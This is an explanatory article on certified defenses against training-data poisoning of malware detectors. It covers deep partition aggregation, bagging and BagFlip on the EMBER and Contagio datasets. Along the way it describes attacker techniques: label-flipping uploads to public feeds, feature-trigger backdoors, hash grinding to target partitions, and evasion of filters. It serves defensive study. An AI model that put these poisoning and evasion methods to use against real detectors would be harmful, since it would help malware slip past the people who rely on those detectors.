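# Certified defenses against training-data poisoning in malware detectors

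## What does a poisoning certificate promise about a malware detector?

Malware detectors classify files as malicious or benign. Many learn to do this from examples, which the companies that build them often take from public feeds that anyone, including malware authors, can contribute to. An attacker can exploit this openness through data poisoning, which means adding, removing or altering training samples so that the trained detector gives the verdicts the attacker wants.

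Certified defenses are training methods that provide a proof, called a certificate, for a detector's verdict on a particular file. The certificate guarantees that the verdict would have been the same whatever changes an attacker had made to the training set, up to a stated number. Its main appeal is that it holds even against attacks nobody has invented yet. However, a certified verdict can still be wrong, and the certificate does not show whether anyone tampered with the data.

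### How a detector learns, and where strangers' files get in

A static detector judges a file without running it. Software turns the file into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the feature vector. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) describes a widely used method for doing this with Windows executables. Its vector has 2,351 entries, which cover header fields, the libraries and functions that the program imports, the size and entropy of its sections, how often each of the 256 byte values occurs, and counts of items such as web addresses among its printable strings. A learning algorithm fits a model, often a set of decision trees or a neural network, that turns the vector into a score.

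The detector flags a file when that score exceeds the operating threshold, which the operator chooses. The choice depends mostly on the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of benign files flagged as malware, because every false alarm affects legitimate software. At a threshold of 0.871, Anderson and Roth's baseline model flagged fewer than 0.1% of benign test files (under 100 of 100,000) and caught about 93% of the malware. Allowing an FPR of up to 1% raised detection above 98%. Many real tasks need an FPR below 0.1%, according to the paper on a successor dataset, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025).

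EMBER is also one of the two malware datasets that matter most for certified defenses. It has 600,000 labelled training files and 200,000 test files, each set half malicious and half benign. The test files come from the last two months of 2017 and the training files from before that, so a model is tested on software newer than anything it was trained on. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) distinguishes the 2017 files, with version 1 or version 2 features, from a 2018 collection with version 2 features. A later release, EMBER2024, has 3.2 million files and 2,568 features. The certified-defense experiments on 2,351 features use the original format.

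The other dataset, Contagio, is a much smaller collection of PDF files. The certified-defense work uses 135 features per file, with 6,000 files for training and 4,000 for testing. The difference in size matters when comparing percentages, because 1% of the training set is 60 files in Contagio and 6,000 in EMBER.

Labels are the weak point. Even an expert needs a long time to decide whether a program is malicious, so dataset builders use the verdicts of antivirus products, usually through VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with about 70 of them. For EMBER, Anderson and Roth labeled a file benign if no vendor flagged it and malicious if more than 40 did. They admitted that leaving out the disputed files made the dataset relatively easy. Joyce and colleagues label a file malicious only if five or more unrelated products detect it, and benign only if it comes back clean on a rescan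 at least 30 days after the first upload.

Vendors also have to keep retraining their detectors, because malware changes and a detector gets worse at spotting files newer than its training set, a problem known as concept drift. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) cites an estimate of roughly 560,000 new malware samples a day. This volume has pushed vendors to automate collection, feature extraction and retraining, and each round of retraining adds more files from strangers.

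An attacker can poison a malware detector's training data without breaking into anything. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attacker uploads files to a public platform, antivirus engines label them, and a vendor acquires the labelled feed and trains on it. The paper assumes that the attacker cannot choose the labels, which seems natural when outside engines assign them. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) undermined that assumption. Yang and colleagues searched for the few bytes that determined an antivirus engine's label, then overwrote those bytes in malware or copied them into harmless programs. This flipped the engine's label but barely changed the features that a learned detector relies on.

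### Trigger-less and backdoor attacks

In a trigger-less attack, the attacker changes only the training data, not the file the detector later scans. Yang and colleagues carried out such an attack by adding near-copies of a chosen piece of malware, labeled as benign, to the training data. The retrained detector then classified the original malware as benign. They also ran the attack in reverse, to make a detector block a harmless program.

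A backdoor attack adds a trigger, a feature pattern that sets off the planted behaviour. Severi and colleagues chose a few influential features and set them to particular values in benign files, so that the model learned to associate that combination with harmless software. The attacker then puts the same values into malware before releasing it. This takes more preparation, but one trigger can work for many pieces of malware. It is also harder to defend against, because a proof about an unmodified file does not apply to the altered one.

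### What the proof establishes

Write *D* for the training set, whose members are feature vectors paired with labels, and *A*(*D*, *x*) for the verdict on file *x* by a detector trained on *D*. The algorithm must be repeatable, so that the same data always give the same model, which programmers can arrange by fixing the random seeds. The distance between a clean set *D* and a poisoned set *D′* is the size of their symmetric difference, |*D* ⊖ *D′*|, meaning the number of samples that belong to one set and not the other. A certificate of size *r* for *x* is a proof that

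*A*(*D′*, *x*) = *A*(*D*, *x*) for every *D′* with |*D* ⊖ *D′*| ≤ *r*.

The certified radius of *x* is the largest *r* for which the defense can supply this proof. It is a lower bound, so the verdict may survive more poisoning than the defense can prove. In a backdoor attack the attacker can also change the file, so *A*(*D′*, *x′*) must equal *A*(*D*, *x*) for every such *D′* and every *x′* that the attacker could make from *x*, for instance by changing up to a fixed number of features. If *r* is zero, only the file can change, and the proof becomes an evasion certificate.

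A certificate's promise has to be proved from the way the detector learns, because there are too many possible poisoned training sets to test them all. With 1,000 training samples and ten modifications, there are already more than 10³⁰ (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022, *BagFlip*). For example, the detector can take a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, so that each planted file can affect only one vote.

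Counting the changes takes some care. For example, a training set might contain three files: a calculator *a*, a text editor *b* and a trojan *c*.

| What the attacker does | Poisoned set | Samples found in only one set | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts a file *d* | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *d* | 1 |
| Deletes the trojan | *a*, *b* | *c* | 1 |
| Alters the editor into *b\** | *a*, *b\**, *c* | *b* and *b\** | 2 |

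Modifying a sample counts as two changes, deleting the old sample and inserting a new one. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) notes that changing only a file's label also counts as two, because the label is part of the sample. A radius of 10 therefore covers ten inserted samples or five modified ones.

Published results do not all use this count. BagFlip counts a modification as one change and considers only modifications, so the training set keeps its size. PECAN, published a year later by the same researchers (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023), uses the symmetric difference. To cover an attacker who modifies 600 files, or 0.1% of EMBER's training set, a certificate needs a radius of 600 under BagFlip's convention and 1,200 under PECAN's. For a public feed, the insertion count is probably more relevant, since an uploader can add files but normally cannot change those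 already in a vendor's archive.

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test files that the detector classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least that large. Suppose a detector classifies three of five test files correctly, with radii of 12, 4 and 0, and the other two incorrectly, with radii of 9 and 2. The two incorrect classifications don't count at any radius, even though they are certified too. The detector's certified accuracy is therefore 60% at radius 0, 40% at radius 3 and 20% at radius 10.

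### A stable verdict can be a wrong one

The certificate for that last file is valid because no attacker limited to nine changes could have altered the verdict. But the verdict is wrong, and it would also have been wrong if the detector had been trained on clean data. As Rosenfeld (2020) writes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways." The proof rules out only errors caused by tampering with the training data within the stated limit.

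The proof covers every change of the stated size, including helpful ones, which is awkward for malware detectors in particular. If a detector classifies a new trojan as benign with a certified radius of 50, then adding 50 correctly labelled samples of that trojan's family to the training set will not fix the error. Operators retrain detectors largely to change verdicts like this one, so a large radius is useful only when the verdict is right.

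### Starting from a training set that may already be poisoned

The definition starts from a clean set *D*, but a real operator has only a training set that may contain poisoned files. The guarantee still applies because the symmetric difference between two sets has the same size in either direction. Suppose the operator trains on the suspect set and obtains a radius of 40 for some file. Every training set within 40 changes of the suspect one then leads to the same verdict on that file. If the attacker made at most 40 changes, the unknown clean set is among them, so the verdict is the one that clean data would have produced. In BagFlip, Zhang and his co-authors call starting from the clean set and starting from the suspect set equivalent. In PECAN, they prove the guarantee from the suspect set as a separate theorem, which also covers a scanned file that already carries a trigger.

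The guarantee applies only if the number of planted files is within the certified radius. An attacker who planted 500 files may have flipped the verdict, and the operator could still compute a radius of 40 for the flipped verdict. That certificate would be correct but useless. To rely on a certificate, the operator needs an independent reason to believe that the number of planted files is within the radius, which the proof does not provide.

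Poisoning can also shrink the radius without changing the verdict. Suppose a file has a radius of 50 on clean data and an attacker plants 20 files. The verdict holds, but the original proof now guarantees it against only 30 further changes to the poisoned set. Because 30 is more than 20, the operator can still confirm that an attack of that size didn't change the verdict. If the attacker had planted 30 files, the remaining guarantee could be as low as 20, and the operator might be unable to confirm the verdict even though it was safe. In the worst case, confirming a verdict from poisoned data requires a clean radius of twice the number of changes the attacker made. The main PECAN experiments measure certified accuracy on clean benchmarks, which shows how many verdicts would hold, but an operator under attack may be able to confirm fewer.

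### Average guarantees and filters

"Certified defense" meant something else in earlier work. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt et al., 2017) derives approximate upper bounds on how much any attack can raise the average test loss when the defender removes outliers and trains on the remaining data. The bounds assume that the training and test data have similar distributions and that removing outliers does not distort the clean data much. On images of handwritten ones and sevens, the certified test error was at most 7% for an idealised filter that does not depend on the poisoned data. When the filter had to learn what is normal from the poisoned data, an attack that added about 3,900 poisoned images, equal to 30% of the clean set, raised the test error to 40%.

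Even a tight bound on average error would not help much against a malware author who needs one specific file to get through. An error rate of 1% on EMBER's test set allows 2,000 wrong verdicts, and the attacker's file can always be one of them. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, poisoned detectors misclassified most of the chosen targets, yet the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points on ordinary test files. Per-file certificates address this kind of attack without assuming that training and test data resemble each other, but they do not guarantee any level of accuracy on future files.

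Practice-oriented work more often uses filters without proofs. Activation clustering, one of the methods that *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) reviews, splits the training samples into two groups by their activity in a neural network's last hidden layer and discards the smaller group. Dolejš and colleagues built a filter specifically for malware feeds. It adds a file to the training set only if three models agree, one trained on files' byte distributions, one on their strings and libraries, and one on their structure. The filter stopped 95.6% of the poisoned files and kept 84.5% of the clean ones.

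Those numbers are useful, but they describe only one attack. The 95.6% refers to the heaviest manipulation in the study, with eight added import entries and eight added sections per file, and the structural model alone caught 94.2%. The lightest manipulation, with two added imports, did the most harm to detection. An attacker who knows how the filter works can also design files to evade it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, built attacks that got past filters of this general type. A certificate depends only on how many files the attacker plants, not on how they are crafted. A filter trained on separate, trusted data could reasonably be combined with a certificate to reduce the number of planted files the certificate has to cover.

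## How does splitting the training data limit what poisoned files can do?

Levine and Feizi introduced deep partition aggregation (DPA), in which the operator splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and lets the models vote on every scanned file. Each planted file affects only one model, so it can change at most one vote. An attacker has to change many votes to change the verdict. The proof of this limit relies only on counting votes, so it holds for any kind of model.

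### From hash to verdict

The operator chooses the number of parts, *k*, and a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a file into a large whole number. The remainder after dividing that number by *k* determines which part the file joins. With *k* = 3,000, for example, a file whose hash is 7,000,123 joins part 1,123. Levine and Feizi worked with images and used the sum of the pixel values as the hash. For malware, a natural choice would be the SHA-256 hash that Anderson and Roth list for every file in EMBER.

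A learning algorithm then trains *k* base classifiers, each on the files in its own part. When the detector scans a new file, every base classifier votes and the class with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins. EMBER numbers benign files 0 and malicious files 1, so a tied vote gives a benign verdict. (Bagging, the main alternative to DPA, trains on random samples that can overlap, and its guarantee needs a different argument.)

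### The theorem and why it holds

Write *n*(*c*) for the number of votes for class *c*, and suppose that *c* wins. Levine and Feizi's Theorem 1 gives the scanned file a certified radius of

*r* = ⌊ ( *n*(*c*) − max [ *n*(*c′*) + *t*(*c′*) ] ) / 2 ⌋.

The maximum runs over all the other classes *c′*, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The term *t*(*c′*) is 1 if *c′* has a lower number than *c*, and would therefore win a tie, and 0 otherwise. A malware detector has only two classes, so the radius simplifies to ⌊*m*/2⌋ for a benign verdict and ⌊(*m* − 1)/2⌋ for a malicious one, where *m* is the vote margin.

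Suppose the attacker inserts one file. Its hash puts it in one part. The other *k* − 1 parts are unchanged, so training on them gives the same base classifiers, which vote as before. The base classifier trained on the planted file might behave in any way, but it has only one vote. At worst it switches from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the margin by two. Deleting a file also changes only one part, so it too shrinks the margin by at most two.

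After *r* insertions and deletions, at most *r* parts change and the margin shrinks by at most 2*r*. The winning class stays the same if the original margin was at least 2*r*, or at least 2*r* + 1 if a tie would go to the other class. The largest *r* that meets this condition is the radius in the theorem.

This count assumes the worst case, in which every planted file controls a base classifier's vote and no two planted files land in the same part. In practice, one bad file among a few hundred often won't change its classifier's vote. Proving that would require analyzing the learning algorithm, and DPA works with deep neural networks because it doesn't need that analysis.

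### A worked example at EMBER's size

Zhang and colleagues ran DPA on EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files, split into 3,000 parts of about 200 files each. If 2,700 base classifiers vote for one verdict on a file and 300 vote for the other, the margin is 2,400.

| Verdict on clean data | Worst case after 1,199 insertions | Worst case after 1,200 insertions | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
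| Benign (class 0) | 1,501 to 1,499, still benign | 1,500 to 1,500, the tie goes to benign | 1,200 |
| Malicious (class 1) | 1,501 to 1,499, still malicious | 1,500 to 1,500, the tie goes to benign | 1,199 |

The benign verdict therefore survives any 1,200 insertions, or 0.2% of the training set. If the attacker modifies existing files instead, each modification can affect two parts, the one that loses the old version and the one that gains the new version. The same vote withstands 600 modified files, or 0.1% of the training set, for the benign verdict and 599 for the malicious one. The difference comes from the tie-breaking rule, and an operator can remove it by choosing an odd number of parts, so that two classes cannot tie.

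Reaching these numbers requires nine in ten base classifiers to agree, and even complete agreement would not raise them much. The margin cannot exceed *k*, so the certified radius cannot exceed ⌊*k*/2⌋. With 3,000 parts, the limit is 1,500 insertions, or 0.25% of EMBER's training set, however good the data or models are. An attacker who controls half of the base classifiers can at least force a tie, and the proof allows for the possibility that one planted file per classifier is enough to control it.

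Raising this ceiling takes more parts, which leaves less data for each. To cover insertions equal to 1% of EMBER's training set, or 6,000 files, the operator would need at least 12,000 parts of about 50 files each, and every base classifier would have to agree. Classifiers trained on so little data make more mistakes, which reduces the margin. In an extreme case, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that splitting the labels of Cora-ML, a citation network with few labels, into 80 parts cut accuracy from about 79% to about 40%.

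### Assigning files to parts

The proof only works if adding or removing a file never moves another file to a different part. The assignment rule can therefore use the file itself, but not the other files, their number or their order. Assigning each file by its SHA-256 fingerprint meets this requirement. If files were instead dealt out in order of arrival, an attacker who got one early file removed would shift every later file to a neighbouring part, and all 3,000 base classifiers might change. Making each part a cluster of similar files would also fail, because a few planted files could shift the boundaries between clusters.

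The hash does not have to be secret. Levine and Feizi published theirs, and Gosch and colleagues use MD5, a standard public function. An attacker who knows the hash can choose which part a file lands in by changing a few padding bytes until its fingerprint maps to that part, which takes about 3,000 attempts on average. The attacker would choose parts whose base classifiers currently vote for the winner. This cannot break the certificate, because the theorem already assumes that every planted file lands in a different part and takes a vote from the winner.

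Secrecy might still make an attack less efficient. In the 2,700 to 300 example, 1,200 files placed blindly would land in about 990 different parts, roughly 890 of them on the winning side. The guarantee doesn't cover any such benefit, so an operator shouldn't rely on it.

### Making training repeatable

An unchanged part must also produce an unchanged model. Levine and Feizi therefore fix the random seed and sort the samples in each part before training, so that their original order makes no difference. They use each part's number as its seed, because base classifiers that shared a seed tended to make the same mistakes even when trained on entirely different data. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022), which adapts DPA to predicting numbers, likewise requires only that each model's prediction follow deterministically from its training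 set and the input. Decision trees and neural networks can both meet this requirement.

If a vendor updates its models instead of retraining them from scratch, and every base classifier starts from last month's shared detector, a file planted last month has already influenced all of them. To prevent this, each part of the data would need its own line of models, or all the models would need a common starting point trained only on trusted data. One planted file can also affect every base classifier if the operator tunes settings, such as the number of training rounds, on pooled data that strangers can add to.

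### How preprocessing can void the guarantee

Much of the preprocessing in a malware pipeline can carry information from one part of the training data to another. Suppose the operator rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1, using the smallest and largest values in the whole training set. A Windows executable has a field for how much memory it will occupy, which can hold values up to about four gigabytes. An attacker who uploads one file with the maximum value pushes the rescaled values of this feature towards zero for all ordinary files. The file changes the training data in all 3,000 parts, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

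Levine and Feizi found a milder version of this problem in the image-classification code they built on. The code computed its normalisation constants from the entire training set, even when training on a small subset, so they changed it to compute the constants separately for each part.

Feature selection has the same flaw. If the operator keeps the 500 features that best separate malware from benign files across the whole training set, one extra file can swap the 500th and 501st features, which changes the features that every base classifier trains on.

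EMBER's own features avoid the problem because each file's vector depends on that file alone. Anderson and Roth use feature hashing, which is unrelated to how files are assigned to parts. A fixed rule puts each imported function into one of 1,024 numbered slots according to its name. The extraction code also divides the byte counts by the file's own total. A list of the 1,024 most common functions in the training set would serve much the same purpose as the hashing, but it would depend on every training file and could void the proof.

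Near-duplicate removal is harder to deal with, because malware feeds contain many slight variants of the same program and researchers routinely remove many of them. Dolejš and colleagues did this across their whole dataset using TLSH, a fingerprint that is similar for similar files. This caused no problem in their benchmark because they removed the duplicates before any attack. In a live pipeline, the same step would run on data that already contains planted files.

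The danger is clearest in research on privacy proofs, which also compare training sets that differ in one sample. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) took one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and added 256 near-copies that were not similar enough to one another to count as duplicates. The deduplication software removed the copies if the original was present and kept them if it was absent. Two training sets that had differed in one image therefore differed in 256 after deduplication. The proof limited the privacy loss to no more than 1 on the standard scale, but the real loss was at least 7.5.

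An attacker could upload a file that resembles many genuine malware samples that do not resemble each other. Deduplication might then delete those samples from hundreds of parts at once. Gosch and colleagues prove a general version of the theorem that covers such cases. If one change can affect up to *d* parts, the operator has to divide the usual radius by *d*. With *d* = 256, a radius of 1,200 covers only four uploads. For a real malware feed, *d* could be much smaller or larger than 256, and without an upper limit on *d* the operator has no certificate. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (2024) derives similar limits for privacy proofs, covering deduplication, scaling and several other preprocessing steps.

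Removing exact duplicates is safe if the operator compares the same content that the hash uses, because identical files then have the same hash and are already in the same part.

Operators install outlier filters to stop poisoning, but if a filter learns what a normal file looks like from the whole training set, planted files can shift that standard so that the filter removes genuine files from many parts. Dolejš and colleagues tested a filter that avoids this weakness as long as the separate data they trained it on are clean. It evaluates each incoming file on its own, so one planted file cannot affect whether another is accepted.

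This suggests two remedies. The operator can run a preprocessing step separately inside each part, where it counts as part of training, or fit it once on trusted data, since Gosch and colleagues' theorem explicitly allows all parts to share data that the operator knows to be clean. Scaling should work reasonably well inside a part. Near-duplicate removal will not, because two similar files have only a 1 in 3,000 chance of landing in the same part, so nearly all the duplicates would survive.

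Labels can create the same kind of connection. If an antivirus engine that supplies the labels learns from the same public feed, a planted file could change how the engine labels other files. Each relabelled file is another change to the training set, so an operator who counted only the attacker's uploads would underestimate the size of the attack.

### When the attacker can change only labels

Levine and Feizi designed a variant, semi-supervised DPA (SS-DPA), for operators who trust their training files but not the labels. Each base classifier can learn from all the files but uses only the labels in its own part. Because training *k* models on all the files would be very slow, one neural network first learns general features from the unlabelled files, and each base classifier then learns from its few labels using those features.

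SS-DPA sorts the files and assigns them to the parts in turn, which makes the parts equal in size. This is safe here because the attacker cannot add or remove files, so the order never changes, but it would be unsafe in ordinary DPA. The formula for the radius is the same, but the radius now counts changed labels, each of which affects only one part. A changed label also affects only one part in ordinary DPA if the hash ignores labels, as a SHA-256 hash of the file does. A radius of 1,200 then covers 1,200 changed labels instead of 600.

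The theorem for SS-DPA also assumes that no file appears twice with different labels. Malware data can easily break this assumption, for instance when two feeds give the same program different labels. Levine and Feizi solve this by attaching all of a file's labels to a single entry and counting any change to those labels as one change.

The guarantee against changed labels can be very strong when a model can learn most of what it needs from the unlabelled files. In a test on 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens, Levine and Feizi gave each part of the training data a single label. An algorithm had already sorted the unlabelled images into two clusters, so the labels only had to show which cluster was ones and which was sevens. Accuracy was 95.5%, and changing 5,952 of the labels (45.8%) could not have altered any of the correct classifications. Software is unlikely to sort so neatly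 into malicious and benign clusters, since both come in many kinds.

SS-DPA's assumption that the files can be trusted is usually wrong for a public malware feed. Uploaders add new files, and even one new file changes the sorting order and enters the training of the shared network, so it can influence every base classifier. When Dolejš and colleagues planted altered malware labelled as benign, the false labels caused the damage, since the detector's performance stayed stable when the same files had correct labels. The SS-DPA guarantee still doesn't cover this attack, because it added new files. SS-DPA would suit a company that keeps a fixed archive of files it trusts and gets the labels from outside.

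### The first results, on images

Levine and Feizi tested both methods on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. The table's last column gives the largest attack at which certified accuracy was still 50%.

| Dataset and method | Parts | Labelled images per part | Accuracy without an attack | Attack size at 50% certified accuracy |
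|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DPA | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 insertions or deletions |
| MNIST, SS-DPA | 3,000 | 20 | 93.9% | 645 changed labels |
| CIFAR-10, DPA | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 insertions or deletions |
| CIFAR-10, SS-DPA | 1,000 | 50 | 89.0% | 392 changed labels |

DPA's figure of 509 for MNIST is about 0.85% of the training set, while its figure of 9 for CIFAR-10 is under 0.02%. Twenty images per part are enough to learn something useful about digits, but photographs need far more. Splitting CIFAR-10 more finely, into 250 parts, lowered the figure from 9 to 5, and with 1,000 parts the classifier got fewer than half of the test images right even without an attack. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improved on DPA by using each sample to train several base classifiers.

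The MNIST result makes the defense look a little better than it would be for malware detection. The base classifiers there were right only 49.5% of the time on average, yet their combined vote was right 93.4% of the time because their mistakes were spread over nine wrong digits. A malware detector has only one wrong answer for each file, so every mistake is a vote for that answer, and base classifiers that were right half the time would produce almost no margin.

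DPA also needs more computation and storage than a single detector. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) points to the resources needed to train, store and query thousands of models. Training is easier to manage than scanning, since each file goes into only one model. The 3,000 MNIST models took about 16 seconds each to train, or 13.5 hours in total on a single graphics processor, and an operator can train many of them at once. Scanning takes extra computation for as long as the detector is in use, because every file has to pass through all 3,000 models.

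## How does bagging give a guarantee, and what has it certified on malware data?

Bagging is older than DPA and also takes a vote among many base classifiers, but it trains each one on a random sample of the whole training set, called a bag. Two bags can share files, and a planted file can appear in several bags or in none.

In *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) proposed bagging as a defense against poisoning in systems such as spam filters and intrusion detectors. Earlier work had found that bagging reduces the influence of outliers, especially if the most unusual samples are less likely to enter a bag. Biggio and colleagues argued that poisoned samples are a kind of outlier. The heuristic is sensible, but they proved no guarantee, and an attacker can try to make poisoned files look ordinary. In *Intrinsic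 Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved a guarantee that holds whatever the poisoned files look like.

### How many bags the poison can reach

Suppose the training set has *n* files, and the operator fills each bag by drawing *k* files at random, putting each one back before the next draw. If an attacker has altered *r* of the *n* files, each draw misses them with probability 1 − *r*/*n*. The draws are independent, so the probability that a bag contains no altered file is

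(1 − *r*/*n*)^*k*.

A base classifier trained on a clean bag votes exactly as it would have without the attack. Now imagine training on every possible bag, and let *p* be the share of these classifiers that vote for the winning verdict. In the worst case, every bag with an altered file used to produce a vote for the winner and now produces a vote against it. In a detector with two classes, the verdict still stands if

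*p* − [1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)^*k*] > ½.

Jia and colleagues' full theorem also has rounding terms, which are far too small to matter here.

Even a unanimous vote (*p* = 1) is safe only while more than half of the bags are clean. This caps *r*/*n* at 1 − 2^(−1/*k*), which is close to ln 2/*k*, or 0.69/*k*. With bags of 300 files, the cap is about 0.23%, or roughly 1,380 of EMBER's 600,000 training files.

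| Altered files | Bags with at least one altered file | Share of votes the winner needs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (0.05%) | 13.9% | 63.9% |
| 600 (0.10%) | 25.9% | 75.9% |
| 900 (0.15%) | 36.3% | 86.3% |
| 1,200 (0.20%) | 45.2% | 95.2% |
| 1,384 (0.23%) | just under 50% | almost 100% |

The ceiling as a percentage of the training set depends only on the bag size, but the number of files it represents grows as more data is collected. With bags of 300 files, a training set of three million files has a ceiling of about 6,900 altered files.

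Smaller bags let the guarantee cover a larger percentage of the training set. To cover 1%, a bag could hold at most 68 files, and bags that small lower accuracy, just as small parts do in DPA. Jia and colleagues saw this trade-off on MNIST, where larger bags gave higher accuracy without an attack but made certified accuracy fall faster as the attack grew. With 1,000 bags of 100 images, certified accuracy was 91.1% at 100 poisoned images (0.17% of the training set).

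Small bags also explain why bagging outperformed earlier certified methods, which trained every model on the whole training set and used random noise to limit each sample's influence. In a test on images of ones and sevens, with 50 of the 13,007 training images poisoned (0.38%), the earlier methods certified nothing, while bagging reached a certified accuracy of 96.95%.

Jia and colleagues also proved that their bound is tight without assumptions about the learning algorithm. For any larger attack, there is an algorithm that produces the same votes on clean data but whose verdict changes or ties on some poisoned training set. A better bound would have to use facts about how the models learn.

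### Altered, inserted and deleted files

Jia and colleagues count a modification as one change, as BagFlip does, so their radii are not directly comparable with DPA's. They also derived separate formulas for attackers who can only modify, only insert or only delete files. Consider a file on which 90% of all possible bags agree, with bags of 300 drawn from EMBER:

| What the attacker can do | Bagging, bags of 300 | DPA, 3,000 parts of about 200 |
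|---|---|---|
| Modify files | 1,020 | 600 |
| Insert files | 1,176 | 1,200 |
| Delete files | 3,210 | 1,200 |

(The DPA column is for a benign verdict; a malicious one can withstand one file fewer.)

Deletions do the least damage because they remove votes from the winning label without adding any to the other label. Insertions can add votes to the other label, but the new files spread through the bags at random, so some of the votes they change were already against the winning label. Modifications do the most damage because the attacker can pick files whose bags all voted for the winning label. An attacker who mixes all three methods gains nothing over one who only modifies files, so the guarantee covers 1,020 changes of any kind.

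Bagging does better than DPA against modified files, even though each of its base classifiers trains on more data. DPA's guarantee has to allow for each modified file spoiling two parts of the training data, with no part hit twice. Bagging samples files at random, so some modified files land in the same bag, where the second does no further damage.

### Why the guarantee comes with a confidence level

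The vote share *p* is taken over all possible bags, about 10^1,733 for EMBER. The operator can train classifiers on only a sample of these bags, typically 1,000, and has to estimate *p* from their votes. Jia and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to calculate from these votes how low the true share could plausibly be. They put this lower bound into the formula in place of *p*.

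Suppose all 1,000 classifiers agree on a file. If the operator is certifying only that file, the lower bound on *p* is about 99.2% at a confidence level of 99.9%. Certifying all 200,000 files in EMBER's test set with the same classifiers creates 200,000 chances for a bound to be wrong. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error of 0.1% equally among the files. This lowers the bound for a unanimous vote to about 98.0%.

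The correction therefore makes little difference when the vote is unanimous, but it matters more near the ceiling. By the same calculation, a verdict on EMBER needs about 836 of 1,000 votes to withstand 600 altered files, 923 for 900 files and 987 for 1,200. The correction also lowers the ceiling from 1,384 files to roughly 1,300.

The 99.9% confidence applies to the whole test set at once, so the chance of even one wrong radius among the 200,000 files is at most one in a thousand. This is much stronger than allowing one wrong certificate in every thousand. The remaining risk comes only from bad luck in drawing the bags and doesn't depend on what the attacker does within the radius.

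PECAN, by Zhang and colleagues, objects that the correction allows only a fixed number of predictions before the operator has to retrain thousands of models. Retraining is a burden, but the operator can set the number high because the bound falls slowly as the number grows. Planning for a billion predictions instead of 200,000 would lower the bound for a unanimous vote only from 98.0% to 97.2%.

A bigger problem for malware detection is that the theorem assumes the scanned files are fixed before the operator draws the bags. A malware author violates that assumption by querying the detector repeatedly and keeping the variant that happens to get the most favourable votes from these 1,000 classifiers. DPA does not have this weakness because its guarantee uses the exact vote counts, which leaves no sampling error to exploit.

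The draws must also stay unpredictable. One thousand bags of 300 contain 300,000 draws from 600,000 files, so about 61% of EMBER's training files never enter a bag, while around 100 of them enter five or more. An attacker who knew the draws in advance and could choose which files to alter would need only about 150 files to reach half of the bags. DPA's hash, by contrast, can be public. (Hash-based bagging, a later variant, removes the randomness by letting a hash function choose the samples.)

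Unlike DPA, bagging works with randomized learning algorithms, because *p* already averages over random seeds. The restrictions on preprocessing are the same as for DPA.

### How BagFlip adds noise

Bagging's guarantee is the same whether the attacker changed one feature of a file or all of them. Zhang and colleagues designed BagFlip to give a stronger guarantee when the changes are small. It draws a bag the same way, then randomly flips some features of each file in it. These flips sometimes undo the attacker's change to a feature and sometimes make the same change in a clean file, so the poisoned training set becomes harder to tell from the clean one.

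For the malware datasets, Zhang and colleagues first reduced every feature to two values. BagFlip then keeps each feature's value with probability *ρ* and flips it with probability 1 − *ρ*. In the trigger-less setting, it leaves the scanned file unchanged. BagFlip can also add noise to the scanned file to defend against triggers, but defending against them is much harder.

The proof asks how low the winner's vote share could fall, given its share on clean data. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a calculation that fits a toy training set of two files with one feature each. A bag contains one file, and a feature flips with probability 0.2. The attacker has altered the second file. Three things can happen:

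| What the classifier trains on | Probability, clean data | Probability, poisoned data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second file, showing its original value | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| The first file | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The second file, showing the altered value | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1/4 |

Suppose 95% of the classifiers trained on clean data vote "malicious". The worst case for the defender is that these votes come mainly from outcomes that the attack makes rare. So the calculation assigns them to the outcome with the highest ratio first:

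1. The first 0.4 of the votes shrinks to 0.1 under poisoning.
2. The next 0.5 stays at 0.5.
3. The last 0.05 comes from the outcome that poisoning makes four times as likely, so it grows to 0.2.

The total is 0.8, which is above one half, so the verdict is certified. Bagging without noise would not certify it, because half of the bags contain the altered file. If all of those bags had voted "malicious", the share of "malicious" votes could fall from 0.95 to 0.45, which is below one half.

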